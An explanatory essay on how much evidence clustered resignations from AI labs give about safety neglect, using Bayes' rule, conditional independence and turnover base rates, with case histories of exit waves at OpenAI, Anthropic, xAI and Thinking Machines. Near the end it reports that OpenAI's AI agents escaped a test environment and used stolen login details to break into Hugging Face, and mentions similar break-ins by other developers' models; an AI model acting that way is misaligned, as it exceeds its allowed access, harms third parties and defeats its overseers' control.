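# Clustered resignations from AI labs: how much independent evidence they provide

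## What can an outsider learn from a wave of exits?

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on such companies, defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, such a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Some of the labs' safety staff work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act reliably as humans intend. Others test new models for dangerous abilities (helping someone build a biological weapon, for example), design safeguards, or work on the policies by which a lab decides what to release.

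An exit is any departure from a lab, whether by resignation or firing. A wave is several exits, from one or more labs, close enough in time that people discuss them together. For instance, at the start of October 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had quit and was arguing that AI labs should run like nuclear plants. Less than a week later, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". The three accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety.

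Outsiders read such exits closely because they can see little else of what happens inside the labs. Developers know what safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests, but much of this never becomes public, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier (though the team had also changed many of the indicators and added companies), and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were all in a middle group that averaged 36. Labs also increasingly use their most capable models internally for AI research, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes how the lack of information about this keeps policymakers from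 assessing the risks. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, but they may redact trade secrets, and their reports on serious incidents and on risks from internal use go to a state office and are exempt from California's public records law.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former AI lab employees wrote in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but that broad confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking. A lab cannot easily hide a resignation, even if it can stop the person from discussing it. Some people present their resignation as a judgment on the lab. Saunders (2024), formerly of OpenAI, told US senators about resigning after losing faith that the company would make responsible decisions about artificial general intelligence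 (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work. Even one such resignation can shift opinion considerably. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how public attention to AI risk surged after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the risk of human extinction, and how statements by AI company CEOs added to that attention.

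### What the exits are supposed to be evidence of

The hypothesis to test is that a named lab neglects safety much more than outsiders believe. "Neglects" means that safety work gets fewer people, less computing power or less say in decisions than the risks warrant. OpenAI's Superalignment team provides an example of what would count. The company set up the team in 2023 to solve alignment before AI became too powerful to control, and publicly pledged it a fifth of its computing resources. Jan Leike, the team's co-head, wrote when resigning in May 2024 that it had been "struggling for compute". The hypothesis includes "than outsiders believe" because an exit that only confirms the common opinion of a lab gives nobody a reason to change that opinion.

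This hypothesis is easily confused with the claim that AI is dangerous, which people who stay also believe. When Coxon left, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was not leaving, publicly put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Someone can hold that view and still think their own lab handles the danger as well as any company could.

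Evidence is easiest to miscount for a different claim, that "the industry is careless". In one week of February 2026, people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and CNN (2026) described them as part of a "wave". Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its advertising plans. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with a letter that referred to the company only vaguely and gave no definite reason. Two co-founders left xAI without a clear explanation. At least five other staff also left, and Elon Musk spoke of a reorganisation. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) acknowledged that the reasons varied but identified a "throughline", that people responsible for keeping AI safe were leaving over ethical concerns.

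A wave of exits, if there was one, is a fact about the industry. Anyone asking about Anthropic has only one exit from that week to consider, and they can learn almost nothing about how Anthropic tests its models from Hitzig's objection to advertising on ChatGPT. Anyone asking about OpenAI has Hitzig's resignation and a disputed firing that CNN reported alongside it, and must decide whether manipulating users through advertising counts as a "safety" issue. In the simplest case, with three labs, three grievances and one exit each, the wave may be evidence about the industry but adds only one observation about each lab.

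### One exit

How much should a single exit change an outsider's mind? Bayes' rule gives the answer, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. To get back from odds q to a probability, divide q by 1 + q. The rule, as Orloff and Bloom (2014), in *Bayesian Updating*, set it out for students at MIT, is:

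posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds on the hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after seeing it. The likelihood ratio, which Orloff and Bloom call the Bayes factor, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain lab neglects safety in the sense above. A particular senior safety researcher there would have a 30% chance of leaving this year if the lab neglects safety and a 10% chance if it doesn't, since people also leave for money, family, boredom or a better offer. The likelihood ratio is 30/10 = 3. If the researcher leaves, the odds that the lab neglects safety rise from 1:4 to 3:4, and the probability rises from 20% to 43%. That is a large increase for one resignation, but it is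 still more likely that the lab doesn't neglect safety.

An exit that fits the hypothesis supports it only if the exit would be less likely were the hypothesis false. Orloff and Bloom give a courtroom example from a textbook by David MacKay. Two people left blood at the scene of a crime, one of type O, which 60% of the local population has, and one of type AB, which 1% has. The suspect, Oliver, has type O. If Oliver was there, the chance of finding these two types is 1%, because the other person must be AB. If two strangers left the blood, the chance is 2 × 0.6 × 0.01, or 1.2%. The ratio of the first chance to the second is 0.83, so the blood counts slightly in Oliver's favour even though one sample matches his type.

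Most of the argument about exits concerns the second half of the ratio, which is how often such a person would leave a lab that took safety seriously. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, the legal scholar Salib (2024) answered, in effect, that this would almost never happen. Leike had just resigned together with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and the other head of Superalignment, and Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe had recently left the company's governance team. Salib reasoned that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to work on AI risk, so people who think that risk is deadly serious would leave only if the company had clearly given up on safety. Salib also considered whether safety work had become obsolete, but replied that Leike and Sutskever could then have moved to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable.

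This is a good argument for a ratio above 1, and probably well above 1, but "the only reason" is too strong. Rival labs also hire safety researchers, and a person can lose a power struggle, or lose trust in a chief executive, at a company whose safety work is no worse than outsiders thought. If Salib's premise were strictly true, the second probability would be close to zero and a single exit would be nearly conclusive, so there would be no need to list four.

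### Five exits

Suppose five safety researchers leave the same lab within a few weeks, and each departure has a likelihood ratio of 3. If each departure is independent evidence, the prior odds of 1/4 are multiplied by 3 five times, or by 243 in total. The odds become about 61 to 1, a probability of 98%.

But suppose the other four left only because the first one did, and would have followed that person out of a careful lab just as readily as out of a negligent one. Then, given the first exit, each of theirs is equally probable whether the hypothesis is true or false. Each has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the four together add nothing to the evidence from the first.

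| Exits so far | Odds if every exit counts in full | Probability | Probability if the later exits copy the first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 to 4 | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 9 to 4 | 69% | 43% |
| 3 | 27 to 4 | 87% | 43% |
| 4 | 81 to 4 | 95% | 43% |
| 5 | 243 to 4 | 98% | 43% |

The prior and the ratio are illustrative, since nobody has measured either for a real lab, but the gap between the last two columns does not depend on the exact values. The same five resignations can leave an outsider in real doubt or close to certain, depending on how many independent observations they amount to.

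The table also shows the effect of pooling exits from different labs. If one person leaves each of three labs, an outsider who combines the three exits as evidence about a single company reaches 87%, whereas the figure for each lab taken separately is 43%.

### Correlated exits can still be independent evidence

Multiplying ratios is legitimate under a condition called conditional independence: once we fix whether the hypothesis is true, learning of one exit does not change the probability of another. In symbols, with H for the hypothesis and E1 and E2 for two exits,

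P(E1 and E2 | H) = P(E1 | H) × P(E2 | H)

and the same must hold with "not H" in place of H. (The bar means "given that".)

Conditional independence differs from plain independence, where learning of one exit does not change the probability of another. Orloff and Bloom show the difference with dice. A drawer holds five dice, with 4, 6, 8, 12 and 20 sides. Someone picks one at random and rolls it twice, getting a 7 and then an 11. If we know which die it is, the first roll doesn't change the probabilities for the second. If we don't know, the 7 rules out the two smallest dice and raises the chance of an 11 on the next roll from 2.7% to 3.7%. The rolls are therefore conditionally independent but not independent. They are still good evidence of which die was picked, and we can multiply their likelihood ratios.

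Exits can work the same way. With the numbers above, a given researcher has a 14% chance of leaving this year before anyone else does (a fifth of 30% plus four fifths of 10%). After a colleague's exit has raised the probability of the hypothesis to 43%, the chance for the next researcher is about 19%. So the exits are correlated even though neither person has influenced the other. Suppose two researchers each discover, in their own work, that the lab is skipping safety tests, and each resigns over it. The same misconduct caused both exits, but they are still two independent pieces of evidence for it. It would be a mistake to discount a wave merely because its exits go together, since they should do so if the hypothesis is true.

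The multiplication fails when the exits are linked in a way that would exist whether or not the hypothesis is true. A common cause, such as a merger or a boardroom fight, raises many people's chance of leaving at once. Similar people tend to become friends and colleagues, which makes their choices alike (sociologists call this homophily), and a colleague's leaving can make others more likely to quit (turnover contagion). There can also be an information cascade, in which people reasonably follow the choices of those who went before, regardless of their own private information.

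In any of these cases, the right ratio for the second exit compares its probability under the hypothesis with its probability under the alternative, both given that the first exit has happened. That ratio is usually nearer to 1 than the ratio for a lone exit, but not always. If a lab responds to the first resignation by offering everyone else large retention bonuses, a second resignation may give an outsider more evidence than the first did.

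People close to a wave of exits sometimes say that the departures were independent. By August 2024, according to Kokotajlo, the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that this was not "a coordinated thing", just people "individually giving up". This is some evidence against an organised walkout, although Kokotajlo could not speak for everyone's reasons. But uncoordinated exits need not be conditionally independent, because people who never discussed leaving could all have reacted to the same event. That event may have been the boardroom crisis of November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman soon returned. Kokotajlo said in the same interview that the crisis had "sort of sealed the deal".

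Salib's argument depends on the same point. Salib concluded that either the departures signalled a shift at OpenAI against taking safety seriously, or everyone involved, including the ousted board members, was "delusional". It would be strange for all of them to be wrong if each had reached a judgement separately. But if they had formed their view of the company together, or from one shared experience, a single mistake would be enough to make them all wrong.

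## What have the waves at AI labs looked like?

Some of what the people in a wave had in common is public, such as a team, a manager, a triggering event or a next employer. This information is incomplete because most of it comes from journalists and the leavers' own posts, and many people leave without giving a reason. The counts are also uncertain because they depend on who is considered "safety" staff and on whether exits are dated by the last day at work, the announcement or the first news report.

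### The group that founded Anthropic, 2020 and 2021

Anthropic began with a wave of exits from OpenAI. In December 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving. His sister Daniela and several colleagues left around the same time, including Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) also identifies Ben Mann, a former OpenAI engineer, as a co-founder of Anthropic. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) dates Anthropic's founding to 2021 and notes that the company has long pitched itself as more safety-minded than its rivals.

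Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, describes Anthropic's founders as an earlier wave of OpenAI safety staff. That is roughly right, though Brown was lead author of the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, and Clark ran policy. Amodei has since said in interviews that continuing to argue with someone else's vision for a company is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

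The exits in this wave are more clearly linked than those in any other. The founders already worked together, two of them were siblings, and they left to continue working together.

### OpenAI, February to May 2024

When Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, people outside the company began to list the safety researchers who had left in the previous six months, and one list had seven names.

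| Person | Exit | Reason given at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| William Saunders | Resignation, 15 February | None ("no comment") |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Firing, by 11 April | OpenAI alleged a leak of confidential information |
| Pavel Izmailov | Firing, by 11 April | The same allegation |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Resignation, by 18 April | Lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI |
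| Ryan Lowe | Departure, by mid-May | None, beyond having new projects |
| Ilya Sutskever | Departure, 14 May | No complaint about OpenAI; a new project |
| Jan Leike | Resignation, within days of Sutskever's exit | Safety had lost out to products |

The total depends partly on who is counted. The tally leaves out Cullen O'Keefe, who left to direct research at the Institute for Law & AI, because O'Keefe had worked on policy and law. One reader objected that O'Keefe and Kokotajlo had been on the same team, so a list that includes one should include the other, which would bring the total to eight. Within weeks OpenAI also lost its head of nonprofit and strategic initiatives, its head of social impact and its vice president of people, none of whom did safety research.

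At least four of the seven worked on Superalignment, a team of about 20 people by Leike's description. Sutskever and Leike led it, and Saunders and Aschenbrenner were members. Lowe had also worked closely with Leike, and said so in a grateful public post.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and Izmailov together, so their two names on the list reflect one decision. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises the account Aschenbrenner gave on a podcast. In that account, Aschenbrenner had refused to sign the letter in which most OpenAI staff demanded that the board resign during the November 2023 crisis, and had written a memo about weaknesses in the company's security. The blogger warned that this is one side of the story and may be incomplete or partly wrong, but OpenAI had not answered it more than a week later.

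The boardroom crisis also played a part in two of the other exits. Sutskever was one of the board members who tried to remove Altman. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the crisis had "sealed the deal", but that he had started to consider leaving before it happened and regretted not having left then. Three of the seven exits therefore have a documented connection to the crisis, although it isn't the whole explanation for any of them. According to Fortune (2025), employees and investors pressed for Altman's return, which came after five days, and questions about the episode troubled the company for months.

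Bloomberg reported that Sutskever's departure was the last straw for Leike, and theirs is the only pair of exits for which anyone reported that the first caused the second. In his public statement, quoted by Fortune (2024), Leike said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders over what should come first, "until we reached a breaking point", and complained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He did not name Sutskever's exit as a reason in that statement, but the two accounts are compatible, since someone in a long disagreement may resign when an ally leaves.

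The departing employees also gave their public reasons at different times. Saunders declined to comment in February but told senators later that year that he had lost faith in the company. Kokotajlo gave up OpenAI shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth to avoid signing a promise not to criticise the company. Sutskever said in his announcement that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI safely.

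### OpenAI from the summer of 2024

The exits continued through the summer. In an August article, Goldman named eight more people who had left: the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu. The article also reported Kokotajlo's estimate that only about 16 of some 30 AGI safety staff remained.

Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in April, four months before he gave the August figure, though he still had friends working on AGI safety there. The eight new names and the seven from May make 15 people, close to the 14 or so that his estimate implies. But Goldman does not list whom Kokotajlo counted, and new hires or transfers could also have changed the total. After OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May, some of its remaining members moved to other teams and continued similar work, so counting everyone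 on the team as having left OpenAI would overstate the departures.

Kokotajlo suspected that these eight left because they agreed that OpenAI was "fairly close" to building AGI and unready for it. He also complained of a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research about the risks, and of the communications and lobbying staff's growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate about the risks was crucial.

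At least one of the eight gave a different reason. Schulman wrote that he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and said explicitly that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not the reason he left. He went to Anthropic, which Leike had joined in May.

In September 2024 three OpenAI executives announced their exits on the same day: Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research. Altman told staff that they had decided independently of each other, but that the timing of Murati's decision made it sensible to do everything at once. If that is right, the company created the cluster by handling three separate decisions together. Murati later founded a new lab, Thinking Machines, with Zoph as a co-founder. Schulman left Anthropic to join it, and Obsolete reported that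 Lilian Weng, another former OpenAI safety leader, joined too.

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on whether it and the world were ready for AGI, resigned in October. The Obsolete Newsletter reported his resignation and the disbanding of his AGI readiness team. His stated reasons included wanting more independence and more freedom to publish. In January 2025, Fortune reported that the safety researcher Steven Adler had also left OpenAI and had called the race to AGI a risky gamble.

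A job change within a company can look like part of the same trend. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over OpenAI's Preparedness team, which deals with catastrophic risks, in July 2024. Obsolete reported the following spring that Candela had quietly stepped down weeks earlier. The team lost its leader, but Candela stayed at OpenAI as an intern to build things again after years in management.

### Thinking Machines, January 2026

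A wave in January 2026 had many of the same outward signs but had little to do with safety. On 14 January, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced that three members of Thinking Machines' founding team, Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, were returning to OpenAI. The next day, reports appeared that at least two more of the start-up's researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, were leaving, Guy also for OpenAI. Kahn and Goldman (2026) reconstructed how it happened in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*.

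Simo said that the hiring had been "in the works for several weeks". Metz and Schoenholz would report to Zoph, who would report to Simo, so OpenAI was hiring a team leader along with part of the team. The companies disagreed about whether Zoph had resigned. Murati reportedly told staff that Thinking Machines had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct". Simo told OpenAI staff in a memo that Zoph had spoken to Murati on Monday about possibly leaving, and that Murati had responded on Wednesday by dismissing Zoph. Simo added that OpenAI did not share the concerns about Zoph's ethics.

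A former OpenAI researcher who was in touch with people at Thinking Machines told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise", and that OpenAI was offering people "insane packages" to come back. The researcher also mentioned frustration over the start-up's unclear product plans, but said it had recently eased. Kahn and Goldman also pointed out that young labs are short of computing power and that shares in an established company look less risky. Andrew Tulloch, another co-founder, had already left for Meta in late 2025.

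All this evidence about motive comes from one unnamed person outside the start-up and from the reporters' analysis. But the departures are clearly linked, because at least four of the five went to the same employer, the three founding members had worked there before, and the employer had been planning for weeks to hire them.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, February 2026

Less than a month later, people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in the same week. xAI had by far the most exits. Tony Wu, a co-founder who led the company's reasoning team, announced his departure on Monday 9 February. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, followed on Tuesday. He thanked Musk in a post and promised to stay close to the team as a friend. In *X-odus*, Nolan (2026) counted at least six other researchers who had left in the previous few weeks.

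Half of xAI's 12 founders had left by the week this made the news, but the departures were spread over almost two years. Kyle Kosic moved to OpenAI in mid-2024, and Christian Szegedy left in February 2025. Igor Babuschkin left in August 2025 to start a venture capital firm, and Greg Yang left in January 2026 for health reasons.

Nolan found the exact reasons for the latest exits unclear, but described several things that affected everyone at xAI. Musk had just merged the company with SpaceX, his rocket business, and reportedly planned to take the combined company public by June. There were reports of tension over how fast xAI was developing its products. Governments were also scrutinising xAI because its chatbot, Grok, had produced sexual images of people without their consent. According to CNN, Musk said that xAI had reorganised to grow faster and that this had "required parting ways with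 some people". Some of the exits may therefore have been dismissals.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, posted a resignation letter on Tuesday. Sharma warned that "the world is in peril" and wrote of how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions". Anthropic thanked Sharma and told CNN that Sharma had not been its head of safety or in charge of its safeguards more broadly. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI on Wednesday, after two years there, in a New York Times essay. Hitzig objected to the plan for advertising in ChatGPT because users had confided their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs to it, believing it had no ulterior motive.

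The other OpenAI exit reported that week was a firing. On Tuesday the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, after Beiermeister opposed an "adult mode" that would allow pornographic content on ChatGPT. The firing itself may have happened earlier. OpenAI accused Beiermeister of discriminating against a male employee and said the firing was unrelated to any issue Beiermeister had raised. Beiermeister called the accusation "absolutely false".

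Neither CNN nor Nolan reported that an exit at one of the three labs had led to an exit at another. Within OpenAI, Hitzig and Beiermeister had objected to different products. The tech news site Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded its "mission alignment" team, created in 2024 to promote the company's goal of making AGI benefit everyone. CNN did not connect the disbanding to Hitzig's or Beiermeister's exit.

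### Anthropic and OpenAI, September and October 2026

On the evening of Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X, "I resigned from Anthropic today." Nolan dated the post to Monday, but Huamani and NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) give Tuesday. Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026), which reproduced the post the same night, also supports Tuesday.

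Coxon worked on pretraining, not safety. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, and it makes models more capable. The post described three years of this work at two companies, mostly at OpenAI. According to Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese article on why leading AI researchers desert their companies, Coxon moved to Anthropic only in May and stayed four months.

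Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. According to Coxon, OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first". Coxon told NPR that the worry came from watching how quickly the systems were improving while nobody yet knew how to control them safely. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that Coxon left two months before receiving the right to any company shares.

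Two senior people at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly endorsed much of this and stayed. Hubinger added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned about extinction, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. None of these reports mentions anyone leaving Anthropic with Coxon.

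Three OpenAI researchers also spoke out shortly before they were fired. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) collected their posts. Jasmine Wang replied to Coxon's resignation by warning about the rush towards self-improving AI. On 10 September, Mikita Balesni put the chance that AI could kill all humans above 10%. The next day, Tomek Korbak said he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", but very happy to be allowed to say so. Tech Times UK found no reporting that connected these posts to the dismissals.

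The firings became public before Robinson's essay appeared on 3 October, although the best-known reports of them came after it. The Wall Street Journal had named the three researchers by 1 October. ABC News reported the firings on Friday 9 October, when OpenAI publicly defended them. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that OpenAI's statement that day put the dismissals in the previous week, and that it came a day after the three had published a letter to the company's leadership.

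OpenAI says a single investigation found that all three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. In its first statement, the company accused them of handling such information "outside established company procedures", but did not describe the material or say who had received it. The Wall Street Journal reported that some of it had allegedly gone to an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

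The researchers give a different account. According to Korbak, OpenAI said the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, a nonprofit the company had brought in to investigate a security incident. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor and, according to the letter, had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. They also feared that how OpenAI had described the dismissals, inside and outside the company, would discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety.

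David Robinson, who resigned separately, had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its preparedness framework (the policy for deciding how to handle dangerous abilities in its models) and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. In an Atlantic essay on Saturday 3 October, he argued that OpenAI was rushing from launch to launch without enough care, and that its habit of releasing systems and then strengthening the safeguards as problems emerged had become too dangerous. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down. Reuters wrote only that Robinson had "recently resigned", so he may have resigned before or after the firings. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), a second-hand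 summary of TechCrunch's coverage, noted that TechCrunch had reported no connection between the resignation and the firings.

Much of this is connected to one event. In July, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR investigated the incident, which led to the contacts for which Korbak was told to leave. Robinson's essay also cited the incident, and Marks mentioned break-ins by several developers' models when responding to Coxon. By then, Nolan reported, a July letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development had gathered more than 1,300 signatures from lab employees. Most of the signatories had no part in any of these exits.

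On 5 October, New York Magazine published interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Huxiu, they had left over several years and for different reasons. Some feared losing control of the technology. Others objected to military work, or thought they could study unemployment and the social effects of AI better from outside. In Huxiu's reading, most had known about the dangers when they joined and had since lost trust in the companies' leaders. A reader that week could easily have mistaken the article for news of eight more exits.

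### The waves side by side

The counts below are minimums where the reports name only some of the people who left.

| Wave | Exits | Known links |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2020–21 | At least 7 | Left to found Anthropic together; two siblings |
| OpenAI safety staff, February–May 2024 | 7, or 8 with O'Keefe | At least four from Superalignment; one joint firing; Sutskever's exit reported as Leike's last straw; three connected to the boardroom crisis |
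| OpenAI safety staff, summer 2024 | 8 named | Schulman joined Leike at Anthropic; Kokotajlo denied coordination |
| OpenAI, September 2024 | 3 | Announced on one day; Altman said the decisions were independent; Murati and Zoph then worked at the same start-up |
| Thinking Machines, January 2026 | At least 5 | At least four went to OpenAI; hiring planned for weeks; three joined one reporting line |
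| xAI, February 2026 | At least 8 | Merger with SpaceX and a reorganisation; two co-founders left a day apart |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 2 | None reported; one resignation and one firing, over different products |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 1 | None reported with the exits at OpenAI or xAI |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | 1 | Wang, then at OpenAI, replied publicly to Coxon's exit |
| OpenAI, around 1 October 2026 | 4 | Three fired after one investigation; no reported link to Robinson's resignation; the Hugging Face incident figures in both cases |

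## Could the cluster be chance or a product of coverage?

Exits that have nothing to do with each other still bunch together. Imagine a safety team of 30 people that loses 15% of its members a year and replaces them, so that its size stays the same. It loses 4.5 people in an average year, or 0.375 a month. If people leave independently of each other and no month is special, the number of exits in a month follows a Poisson distribution. When the average is λ, the probability of exactly k exits is

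P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. With λ = 0.375, the probability of a month without exits is 68.7%. One exit has a probability of 25.8%, two have 4.8%, and three or more have about 0.7%. So roughly eight months of the year pass with no exits at all, and the year's four or five exits must fall in the rest. There is about an even chance that some month has at least two.

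Three exits would be surprising in a team and month chosen in advance, but people notice a wave after it happens, whichever month that is. The probability that a team has three or more exits in at least one month of the year is 1 − 0.9933^12, or about 8%. For someone following five such teams, the year contains 60 team-months, and the probability of at least one cluster rises to 1 − 0.9933^60, or about 33%.

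These figures are still too low, because they only count clusters that fit inside a calendar month. Three people who leave between 20 March and 15 April would also look like a wave. If the month-long window can start on any day, the probability of a cluster during the year rises to about 17% for one team and 61% for five. An observer can also choose the length of the window and who belongs to the team after seeing the exits. The May 2024 list of OpenAI departures covered the previous six months, although all seven exits on it fell in the last three, and its compiler had to decide whether O'Keefe counted. Each choice was reasonable, but with enough choices like these, an observer can find a striking cluster in almost any record of exits. Statisticians call this the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, after a man who fires at a barn and then paints the target around the tightest group of holes.

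These percentages are the chances of a cluster when nothing is wrong, not the probability that an actual wave was innocent. To judge an actual wave, an outsider must compare them with the chances at a lab that neglects safety, and it is best to use the whole year's record, including everyone who stayed. Suppose each of the 30 people has the earlier chance of leaving within a year, 30% at a negligent lab and 10% at a careful one, and that three leave in March and nobody else leaves all year. The three exits multiply the odds on neglect by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, so the lab would have looked in crisis in March. But each person who stayed had a 70% chance of staying at a negligent lab and a 90% chance at a careful one, a ratio of 7/9, and 27 of those multiplied together come to about 1/885. The year as a whole therefore divides the odds by about 33, and the probability of neglect falls from 20% to less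 than 1%. This treats the decisions to stay as independent too, which they may not be.

### How many people usually leave?

The 15% was an assumption. The best-known retention figures for individual labs come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks the careers of more than 650 million people. SignalFire (2025) put Anthropic's two-year retention at 80%, the highest among the big AI companies. Fortune (2025) described this as the rate for employees "hired over the last two years", but according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, it is the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still there two years later. The second description fits a two-year rate better. It also means that the figures are old and that OpenAI's figure spans the boardroom crisis of November 2023, so it may include some of the departures that a base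 rate should help to explain.

The last two columns below show the yearly loss these rates imply, assuming it was the same in both years, and the resulting chance of a cluster in a team of 30.

| Lab | Still there after two years | Loss per year | Chance that some calendar month has three or more exits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 3% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | 4% |
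| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 13% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 16% |

A fairly small difference in turnover greatly changes the number of clusters that occur by chance. OpenAI's yearly turnover is 1.7 times Anthropic's, but a chance cluster of three resignations is about four times as likely at OpenAI.

More recent figures measure hires per departure instead. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported an analysis by Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to follow 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten firms. In the third quarter of 2026, DeepMind hired about two of these people for each one who left, down from about 12 in the spring of 2023. In 2025, Meta hired 3 for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Anthropic 22.

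These ratios depend on hiring as much as on leaving, so they are poor measures of how unhappy people are at each lab. If two labs of 100 people each lose ten in a year, and one hires 20 while the other hires 220, their ratios are 2 and 22, although employees at both were equally likely to leave. Zeki also found that research and engineering staff had grown by about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic. If they grew that fast in 2025, the ratios imply that roughly 14% of such staff left OpenAI that year and 4% left Anthropic. These estimates are rough, but OpenAI's is close to the assumed 15%.

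The choice of measure can reverse the ranking. Meta had the lowest two-year retention of the four companies in May 2025. Three months later, according to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025), SignalFire called Meta "Best in Show" because two engineers had joined for each one who left over the previous year. SignalFire considered Anthropic and OpenAI too small and too young to assess their retention well.

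None of these datasets separates safety researchers from other staff, and turnover differs between jobs. SignalFire (2026) found that about 9% of engineers left large technology companies in a year, compared with about 13% of sales staff and designers. It did not publish retention rates for individual AI labs. Zeki's data exclude managers and executives, so they are a poor guide to how often someone like Leike or Murati would leave.

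Ideally, an outsider would compare how fast a lab's safety staff leave with how fast two other groups do. Capabilities researchers at the same lab have the same chief executive and similar pay, and they go through the same reorganisations. If they leave just as fast, the cause probably affects the whole company. Safety researchers at rival labs hear from the same recruiters and have many of the same worries about AI, so if they leave just as fast, the cause probably affects the whole field. Both comparisons can miss neglect of safety, because capabilities researchers sometimes leave over safety too, as Coxon did, and the rival labs may also be neglecting it.

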